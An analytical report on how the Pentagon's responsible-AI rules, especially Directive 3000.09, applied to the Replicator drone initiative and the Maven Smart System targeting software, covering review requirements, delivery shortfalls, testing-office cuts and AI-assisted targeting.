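# Replicator and Project Maven as tests of fast, responsible military AI

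## The Pentagon's rules for responsible AI and the dispute over speed

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to get thousands of cheap autonomous drones to military units by August 2025. Its first round, Replicator 1, sought "attritable" systems, meaning systems cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Officials drew on Ukraine's use of cheap drones against Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Project Maven began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System (MSS), a Palantir product that puts sensor data, AI detections and the targeting workflow on one map. US forces use MSS to find and choose targets.

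The Pentagon wanted both programmes to move fast. It had also promised to keep its AI lawful, tested, traceable and under human responsibility. Its responsible-AI requirements are the rules and reviews meant to fulfil that promise. Officials and outside critics disagree about whether these requirements slow, help or barely affect the adoption of military AI. The disagreement is hard to settle because much of the record is classified.

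### What the requirements consist of

The broadest requirements are five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they build and use ("responsible"). They must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias ("equitable"). The people who work with a system must understand it and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation ("traceable"). Each system must have well-defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life ("reliable"), and its operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways ("governable"). The principles apply to all of the Pentagon's AI, not just weapons, but they do not specify a reviewer or a deadline.

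The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed in June 2022, set out how the Pentagon would put the principles into practice. It covered governance, troops' trust in AI, buying and maintaining AI products, setting requirements, working with outside partners, and the workforce. In January 2023, almost three years after adopting the principles, the Pentagon was still assigning two of its offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for them.

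That assignment appears in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, described it as the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Its central standard requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". This standard is looser than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version has no such ban or requirement either.

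The strictest check in the directive is the senior review. Before formal development of certain autonomous weapons, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. In the first review, officials check the design, including whether it confines an attack to the time and area the commander intends and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, testers must have measured the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and lawyers must have finished their review. A weapon whose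 algorithms or intended targets change substantially must go through both senior reviews again.

Legal review and testing apply to more weapons than the senior review does, including those with less autonomy. The armed services must have lawyers check each weapon they intend to buy or modify against domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. They must also test it realistically, whichever purchasing route they use. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards for these tests. It approves the test plans of the largest programmes and of others on its oversight list, and decides what data the services collect after weapons are fielded.

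### Which rules reach Replicator and Maven

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 depends mostly on who selects the target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a drone that attacks the one vehicle its operator picked out is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if the operator sent it to search an area for any vehicle of that model.

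Replicator 1 includes systems that the directive treats differently. The purchases officials have confirmed include the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that circles until it has a target and then flies into it. The directive does not cover unarmed scout drones. A loitering munition whose operator picks every target is subject to the directive's testing and legal rules but is exempt from the senior review, provided it has no mode intended for autonomous attack.

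Software could change that. One official expected the second batch of Replicator 1 purchases to focus on software that lets systems collaborate "to create lethal effects", according to the Congressional Research Service. If such software lets a group of armed drones choose their own targets, then under the directive the modified drone counts as an autonomous weapon and needs senior review, even if the aircraft is an old design. The Pentagon has released too little about the individual systems for outsiders to tell which of them, if any, needed that review.

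The other exemptions matter more for defensive systems, such as the counter-drone weapons of Replicator's second round. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if it defends a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, or if it defends deployed uncrewed vehicles. In both cases it may target only objects, never people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed them.

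The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate sections on testing and legal review, so those requirements would still apply. When Replicator launched, the power to waive the review belonged to Hicks, who had approved the directive seven months earlier. She was also the initiative's most prominent advocate and was responsible for its schedule.

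Maven differs because MSS is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a human decision and does not itself release a weapon. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover MSS. However, its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to prioritise selected targets, and MSS does work of that kind. A lawyer could therefore argue that MSS is part of the weapon system it feeds. If so, MSS would still be exempt from the senior review, as all semi-autonomous weapons are, but it would be subject to the directive's rules on testing, operator training and readable interfaces. Those rules are the most relevant to a tool that suggests targets to a person.

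| Requirement | Armed Replicator drone | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles and 2022 strategy | Apply | Apply |
| Testing and human-judgment rules of Directive 3000.09 | Apply | Apparently do not apply, unless MSS counts as part of a weapon system |
| Senior review | Applies only if the drone can select and engage targets on its own and no exemption or waiver covers it | Does not apply on either reading |
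| Legal review of weapons | Applies | Apparently does not apply to the software; the law of war still binds the people who use it |

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, set a new course in the AI strategy it issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote "Speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. His list of "blockers" to eliminate included test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements.

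Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the senior review is not required by statute. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the directive, and it is unclear how the board's power fits with the directive's own waiver. The under secretary for research and engineering, who was to set up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

The memorandum also redefined "responsible AI". Under that heading, Hegseth wrote about models free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days, a demand at the centre of the department's later dispute with the AI company Anthropic. That passage does not mention human judgment, traceability or testing. Hegseth did not revoke the 2020 principles, but he told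 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. In June 2026, President Trump also ordered the military and the national security agencies to speed up AI adoption (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

Directive 3000.09 itself still seems to be in force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated the 2023 text as current that summer, but noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

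The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the senior review into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory rules presumably could not waive it. The committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill also specifies what human judgment requires in practice, including a way for operators to intervene or stop the system and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill's outcome was undecided in mid-September. The watchdog group POGO (2026) reported that the House had passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, and that the committee's bill had failed to reach the Senate floor but could still serve as the Senate's text in negotiations.

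The text of the directive stayed the same, but the staff supporting it shrank. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to shed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", which he thought slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Press reports give larger losses, such as the cut of nearly 100 reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop that GAO attributed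 to several factors.

GAO's auditors found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Coverage was thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track purchasing route. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of its roughly 110 active programmes, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Directive 3000.09 still requires the services to test autonomous weapons bought by any route, but the independent office no longer oversees most of the fast-track programmes.

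In August 2026, the testing office's public reports disappeared from its website (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. According to POGO, anyone who had the addresses could still reach the files on 17 August.

The Pentagon also cut back its work on civilian harm. This work matters for Maven in particular because it concerns the results of military operations, whether or not the tool that found the target counts as a weapon. A 2022 action plan aimed to track, investigate and reduce civilian casualties. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) covered the plan's first three years. According to Lawfare's summary, the Pentagon had made progress up to February 2025 on hiring, institutions and instructions,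 but never fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives.

The plan's main institution, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026). The center also lost its database of civilian-harm records, and the Pentagon began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Unlike the senior review, the center is backed by a statute. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Army Times, May 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that statute in May 2025. It also quotes a critic of the defunding of this work, who said, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

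### The dispute over speed

Hegseth is the clearest advocate of the view that the rules take time the United States does not have. He argues that military AI is a race won by the side that learns and updates faster, so a slow, careful process has its own danger. This is a serious argument, since a reviewer may not notice the harm when a delay leaves troops without something they need. But in the January memorandum he named no weapon or software that a test or an ethics review had delayed.

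Others who complain that the Pentagon is slow often blame rules other than those for responsible AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House hearing in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet Replicator's timetable, except in limited cases "outside the normal rules of acquisition budgeting". Greenwalt was describing how the Pentagon buys things, so Congress could not solve the problem by waiving every responsible-AI requirement.

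Hicks took the opposite view, that the rules speed adoption. The 2022 strategy she signed made trust its goal, on the grounds that troops and commanders will not use AI effectively without it. Horowitz similarly defended the directive, calling it "a very responsible approach" to bringing autonomy into weapons, in a remark quoted by CSIS. Engineering practice offers some support for this view. In a separate review of the Pentagon's testing policies, GAO listed early involvement of testers, repeated tests and steady user feedback among the leading practices in product development, and found that the policies for the Pentagon's main purchasing routes lacked most of them. Such testing catches faults while they are easy to fix, but that doesn't mean any particular review builds trust. Commanders may trust a tool because it worked last week, whether or not anyone tested it properly. Supporting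 the argument about trust would require evidence that they are reluctant to use untested systems.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that Directive 3000.09 restrains too little, because it does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons and leaves unclear who decides when a review is necessary. Its best evidence is that the Pentagon seems to have made little use of the senior review. In 2019, seven years into the policy, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions or that every one that did had received a waiver. In January 2023 an official declined to tell civil society groups whether anything had changed.

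That 2019 statement is awkward for Hegseth's side as well, because the review cannot have delayed any weapon if none had gone through it. But it may still have discouraged some proposals. The CSIS analysis called the process "incredibly rigorous", and a programme manager who expects a hard review may keep a human in charge of target selection to avoid it. Human Rights Watch would presumably welcome this effect and Hegseth would not, but neither could easily prove it, because there would be no record of a weapon that nobody proposed.

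### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that the rules cause delays would be a document or a witness with direct knowledge identifying which review held up which system and, ideally, whether the system would otherwise have been ready. Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems by its deadline, according to one former official, but that shortfall is not enough evidence because money, factory output or immature software could each explain it.

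Dated records would be better still, because they would show how long the delay was. Directive 3000.09 ought to produce them, since each senior review begins with a request and ends with a decision, and the acquisition rules are supposed to require written documentation whenever a weapon qualifies for an exemption. Replicator had about 24 months from announcement to deadline, so a one-month review would have used about four per cent of the schedule and a one-year review half of it. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say which figure is closer. Records of waivers would be just as useful, because they would show whether officials routinely set the rules aside, in which case the rules would do little to slow or restrain programs.

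The other side's case would be stronger if investigators traced a harm to a skipped or rushed check. A strike that kills civilians would not be enough on its own, because lawful, well-tested weapons also kill civilians. Investigators would need to find, for example, a fault that realistic testing would have exposed or a target that a reviewer with more time would have rejected. To do that, they need test reports, casualty records and people to compare them, and the Pentagon has had fewer of all three since 2025. If no such case comes to light in the next few years, these cuts will be one of the more likely reasons.

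## Replicator: the goal of thousands of drones in two years and what was delivered

On 28 August 2023, at a defence-industry conference in Washington, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks promised to field attritable autonomous systems at a scale of "multiple thousands, in multiple domains" (quoted in Greenwalt, *DOD's Replicator Program*, 2023) within 18 to 24 months. The Department of Defense said the aim was to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. A year later, Hicks said Replicator was on track to meet its end-of-August 2025 deadline (Air University, *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*).

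### The design

*Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, is the fullest account of how Replicator worked. Both were insiders, and Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter and chose Replicator's name, so neither is a neutral witness.

Under Replicator, Hicks wanted the armed services to speed up work on systems they were already developing. It had no office of its own and, as she stressed in Mobility Engineering's *DoD Replicator Low Cost Autonomy Initiative is Not a New Program*, it was not a new program of record, meaning one with its own lasting line in the defence budget. The combatant commands, which run US forces in each region, set out what they needed. The services nominated systems that might meet those needs, and Hicks chose among them. She and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led a steering group that met every quarter.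 The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the effort between meetings.

Replicator was supposed to save most of its time by running approvals in parallel. Normally one office confirms that a weapon meets a military need and then passes a memo to the next office, and these steps can take one to two years. Replicator's staff put the offices on the same secure call instead. Meanwhile other teams looked for money, estimated unit costs and checked how many systems the manufacturers could build. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement, and units received the first systems in May 2024.

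Hicks had told few people about the plan in advance because she expected opponents inside the Pentagon to delay or weaken it. She therefore announced a number and a deadline before anyone had chosen a system. Her team had checked that enough promising designs existed but could not yet know which factories would have to build them.

She approved a second batch in summer 2024, with more emphasis on software for communications, command and control, and cooperation between different kinds of drone. By that November, more than 30 companies had won hardware or software contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

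### What a billion dollars could buy

In March 2024 Hicks put the cost of Replicator 1 at about $1 billion, split roughly equally between two fiscal years. That averages about $333,000 per system for 3,000 systems, or $500,000 for 2,000, the smallest number that could reasonably count as "multiple thousands".

Less money was available for each drone, since the $1 billion also had to cover software. At an event in August 2025, Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, suggested that a US aerial drone cost around $150,000 to $200,000 and that the country needed to get this down to between $10,000 and $50,000 (transcript in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025). At $200,000 each, 3,000 aerial drones would have cost $600 million, leaving $400 million for everything else.

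Boats were far more expensive. Reuters put the price of the autonomous speedboats the US wanted at up to a few million dollars each. A $2 million boat would use the average budget for six systems. So the goal was affordable in theory if most of the "multiple thousands" were small aircraft. The services also had to pay for new hardware in the second batch themselves, so the full cost may have exceeded $1 billion.

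### How many arrived

T.S. Allen directed Replicator 1 at DIU until about June 2025. At the Brookings event, ten days before the deadline, he said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" to military units by the time he left. Thousands more were on contract and still in production. Allen called this "sort of mission accomplished". It fell short of Hicks's own measure, because she had promised to field the systems, not just order them.

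The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that, according to one former official, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by summer 2025. It linked to the Brookings event, so the official is almost certainly Allen, and its report should not count as independent confirmation of his account. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people and also concluded that Replicator seemed to have fielded only hundreds by the target date, but it too cited the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reported that several current and former officials had suggested a similar figure.

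Allen's count stopped about ten weeks before the deadline. The Pentagon would have had to field more than 1,000 systems in those weeks to reach even 2,000, after delivering fewer than 1,000 in the previous 13 months. That could have happened if several large orders were nearly finished, but no official has said publicly that it did.

The Pentagon's own statements do not give the number of systems delivered. In written testimony in June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth credited Replicator 1 with "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, which could be true even if the program missed its goal. After the deadline, an official told DefenseScoop that the administration was working to ensure the "successful transition" of proven Replicator capabilities to their users, but would not discuss status, cost or progress further.

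Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough drones by the deadline. If it did not, they cannot say why. They think the Pentagon may have reached the goal since then, but their evidence is indirect. For example, they cite the head of Indo-Pacific Command, who said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. His remarks are good evidence that the work continued, but they do not show how many drones were delivered.

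The public target of "multiple thousands" is too vague to measure deliveries against. The Pentagon did set an exact figure but classified it, and executives at some of the companies with contracts told The Washington Times that they never learned it. It is also unclear which drones count toward the total. Kumar said that DIU had bought some autonomous systems under Replicator and others outside it. Officials have publicly named only some of the systems they chose. Hicks and Sherman defend this secrecy as a way to keep China from learning what the US was buying. The secrecy has also made it hard for anyone, including Congress, to hold the Pentagon to its promise, and some members complained that they struggled to get information.

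The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) came out on 2 September 2025, days after the deadline, but the whole report is classified and there is no redacted version. Going by its full title, the evaluation was about whether the first batch of systems could meet Indo-Pacific Command's operational needs, so it might not show how many systems arrived even if the Pentagon released it.

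### Why deliveries fell short

Replicator's funding came late. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget in March 2024, almost six months into the fiscal year. It never passed a regular defence budget for 2025 and instead extended the previous year's funding, which mostly freezes how much can be spent and on what. A separate spending law included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman think was meant to fill Replicator's gap, but the president signed it only on 4 July 2025, eight weeks before the deadline. The chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent $500 million so far. That would pay for 1,500 systems at $333,000 each.

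Some of the hardware did not suit a two-year deadline. *The Wall Street Journal* investigated the delays in September 2025, relying largely on unnamed sources. According to a summary in Taipei Times, some weapons were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers the Pentagon wanted. Three of about a dozen systems were still in development when officials selected them. The Pentagon also bought robotic boats before officials fully understood their limits, and the boats' design was poorly suited to long missions in the Pacific.

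Kumar's account suggests that DIU chose unfinished systems deliberately. DIU mixed designs that were ready for mass production with riskier ones from newer companies, knowing that some might not reach production of hundreds or thousands in time. This was a reasonable way to build up an industry, but it made the delivery target harder to hit. Choosing unfinished systems is also hard to reconcile with Hicks's assurance in August 2024 that Replicator was not like "building fighter jets before the design is done".

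Production of even the mature designs started from a low base. Kumar recalled that the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition and Replicator's best-known purchase, was still being produced in single digits when DIU picked it. Its maker, AeroVironment, later reported that high winds and wildfires in Southern California had shut down manufacturing and supply, although the company was only one of several Replicator suppliers.

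Former officials and industry figures who spoke to The Washington Times mostly blamed others. Some faulted the acquisition system for taking too long to turn contracts into fielded drones. Others faulted DIU for favouring newcomers that had only prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had at first treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it came from the Biden administration. Another said DIU had to buy drones itself during the transition because the services were buying fewer. This last claim is the most useful because purchasing records could confirm it.

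Software was the hardest technical problem. Kumar admitted that in August 2023 she had concentrated on getting more machines, and only later saw that the "real challenge" was getting them to work together. She said the technology becomes much more complex once a group has more than about 30 machines. Allen's team spent about six months collecting the Pentagon's scattered data on autonomous systems before developers could use it. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different manufacturers at once. According to the Taipei Times, at an exercise in California in August 2025, a boat's steering failed and it drifted off, a technical problem delayed the launch of an aerial drone, and software on several boats failed to identify targets correctly.

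A month earlier, during a Navy test off California, an autonomous boat had stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software fault, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, and Reuters obtained videos of the crash. Weeks before that, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out and he declined medical care. One person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside software controlling them. DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters did not describe either test as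 a Replicator event, but DIU had acquired technology for them, and the boats and software were of the kind Replicator was buying.

Kumar said at Brookings the day after the Reuters story that the department was "blowing up some boats" and that testing is supposed to look like that. She has a point, since it is better to find such faults off California than in a war. But the crash happened only weeks before thousands of systems were due in the field.

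Late funding, unfinished designs and slow factories better explain why Replicator delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands than bad software does. Software probably explains little of the shortfall, because a drone that cannot coordinate with other makers' drones still counts as fielded once a unit has it. The software problems matter more to whether a commander could have used thousands of drones had they all arrived on time.

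### The part that responsible-AI requirements played

No published account of Replicator names an ethics review or a senior review under Directive 3000.09 as a cause of delay. These accounts include reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* (in the Taiwanese summary), Reuters and *The Washington Times*, the Brookings discussion, and the history by Hicks and Sherman.

The unnamed sources freely told reporters about bad purchases, rivalries between offices and political neglect, so they had no obvious reason to hide a delay caused by an ethics review. Anyone defending Replicator's managers would have had a good reason to mention such a delay, because an outside review would have been a convenient excuse. An ethics review might still have caused a delay that nobody disclosed.

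Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether any Replicator system went through a senior review. The only public trace is in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), which reports that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. A review need not have taken long. Grady, who helped lead Replicator's steering group, was one of the officials whose approval a senior review required, so the initiative could have run the review alongside its other work.

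It's also possible that no Replicator system needed senior review, since scout drones and munitions whose operators pick every target don't require it. The systems most likely to need approval were groups of armed drones that could choose targets together, and the software for those was the part that did not work well. In that case the rules could not have delayed Replicator much, because the technology was not yet advanced enough for the strictest rule to apply.

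Kumar came closest to calling the rules an obstacle. At the Brookings event, the moderator asked which of several speculative capabilities might be achievable in five to ten years. Kumar thought all were technically feasible and that the organisational and human side would take longest, including the need to "work through the autonomy policy directive" and decide where human judgment belongs. She was talking about future systems, and she listed the directive alongside prototyping, testing and fielding. Still, her remark suggests that an experienced manager expected the policy to take real effort once the technology was ready.

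Testing is a harder case, because it is a responsible-AI requirement and a failed test apparently led DIU to pause the L3Harris contract. But the boats had already collided when DIU stopped the work, so the test only revealed the problem. Without the test, the Navy might have had more boats by August, but with the same faulty software.

Outside groups worried that Replicator had too few checks. Hicks tried to reassure them in September 2023. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she said, according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023). Her statement doesn't rule out autonomous targeting, because a commander can be responsible for launching a weapon that then finds its own target.

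In a letter of 26 March 2024, Public Citizen (2024) and 13 other civil-society groups, including the American Friends Service Committee and Win Without War, asked Hicks and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to state that Replicator would not involve autonomous weapons. Hicks had said only that attritable autonomous systems and weapons were "not synonymous". The groups argued that AI weapons would face battlefield conditions they had not been programmed for, and that swarms carried extra risk because their members could interact unpredictably. They also feared that ambiguity about US intentions could set off an arms race.

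Public Citizen's *Deadly and Imminent*, published about a year after Replicator's launch, criticised the Pentagon for still not clarifying the matter and accused it of designing a programme with few administrative hurdles and lower testing thresholds for new weapons. The claim about administrative hurdles fits Hicks's own description, but approvals can run in parallel without lowering the standard for passing them. The claim about testing is hard to check without the test plans. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that the delays were "totally predictable" because the Pentagon had never developed weapons that quickly. He thought the more important question was how to test new technologies adequately.

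### What came after

In August 2025, as the deadline arrived, the Pentagon moved Replicator 1 from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new unit under Special Operations Command. Replicator's counter-drone phase went to a separate task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. Taipei Times reported that DAWG had less than two years to deliver the autonomous systems the Pentagon wanted. The Washington Times found that some people close to the programme disliked the move because they thought a special-operations unit would make Replicator's work less accessible to the other services. Others said DIU had always planned to hand Replicator over.

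DAWG puts software first. Defense One (2026) describes an effort to write autonomy software that troops can load onto any cheap drone. One of the first aircraft to get such software is LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that US forces have sent to the Middle East. Kumar said at Brookings that she and her colleagues had started work on a copy of Iran's Shahed drone, which appears to be LUCAS. She did not call it a Replicator system, so LUCAS does not belong in Replicator's count.

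DAWG had $225 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $55 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much, according to a speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The same speaker warned that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". If DAWG's software works, the question of senior review will be much harder to avoid than it was under Replicator.

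Hegseth also began a wider buying campaign with a July 2025 memorandum titled "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance". That November the Army secretary announced plans to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Hicks and Sherman believe that Replicator laid the foundation for these purchases. It may have helped, especially by bringing new companies into the market, but the Pentagon would have moved towards cheap drones anyway because of the war in Ukraine.

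Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Reuters reported that the Pentagon wants cheaper, AI-driven systems in place of some costly conventional weapons (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Trevithick reported that the command is to develop autonomous and robotic forces across all the services but will not start work until late 2027 (*Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo was still setting near-term deadlines for organising the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

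## How Project Maven was built, tested and fielded

Maven's managers have had nine years to deliver, while Replicator's had two. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some of the footage went unreviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Satellite images made the problem worse, and in 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

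The first version searched the video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google worked on it until 2018, when Palantir took over as the main industry partner and later built MSS. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the computer vision software, so an accuracy figure for that software does not measure MSS as a whole.

### From a detection to a strike

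The process starts with data. In 2024 the version of the Maven Smart System at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data includes drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from early 2024, also lists phone locations and social media posts.

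Computer-vision models search the images for military equipment and put a yellow box around each potential target. They also identify changes, such as a build-up of vehicles that may indicate a new base. Each box is a detection, meaning the software's unverified estimate of what the image shows. Human analysts are responsible for checking it.

The detections appear on a map that all users share. Blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that US forces should not strike. The outlines depend on existing records, so a school that nobody has recorded as a school will not get one.

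A user selects a detection they think is worth attacking and puts it forward as a target. MSS then compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an algorithm can rank them. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it can also suggest an attack route and a munition. A person picks an option and sends the order to strike from the same screen. The unit that receives the order releases the weapon, and the MSS user watches the result through drones or other sensors.

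Much of the time saved has little to do with AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. A shared map without AI would have solved part of this problem.

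Officials have described the human's role in two slightly different ways. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said, "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end" (Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Cooper's promise is narrower, since it would still hold if nobody checked the earlier steps. Directive 3000.09 may not cover MSS, so it may not require the human role that either official described.

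### What the language models added

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to classified networks. Claude ran inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects MSS to language models. Users could now ask the system questions in ordinary English, including about patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, that such models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action.

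Some of the new tools are for office work. One analyses uploaded documents, and another lets people build language-model functions without writing code. A third helps staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

Klare writes that commanders can ask the system for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, he says, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Scientific American described Claude's work more modestly, as summarising information for the department.

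Ranking is harder to supervise than object detection. An analyst can often spot a wrong label at once by comparing the yellow box with the image under it. To check whether one command post matters more than another, the analyst has to go back to the intelligence behind the ranking, which takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

### How well it worked

The best-known accuracy figures date from February 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time, according to the summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

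The summary does not give the number of images, the kinds of object or the test conditions. It also doesn't separate missed objects from wrong labels, which matters because checking the software's labels catches only the second kind of error. An analyst who checks every yellow box can catch a tractor labelled as a tank, but would also have to search the original image to find a tank that the software missed.

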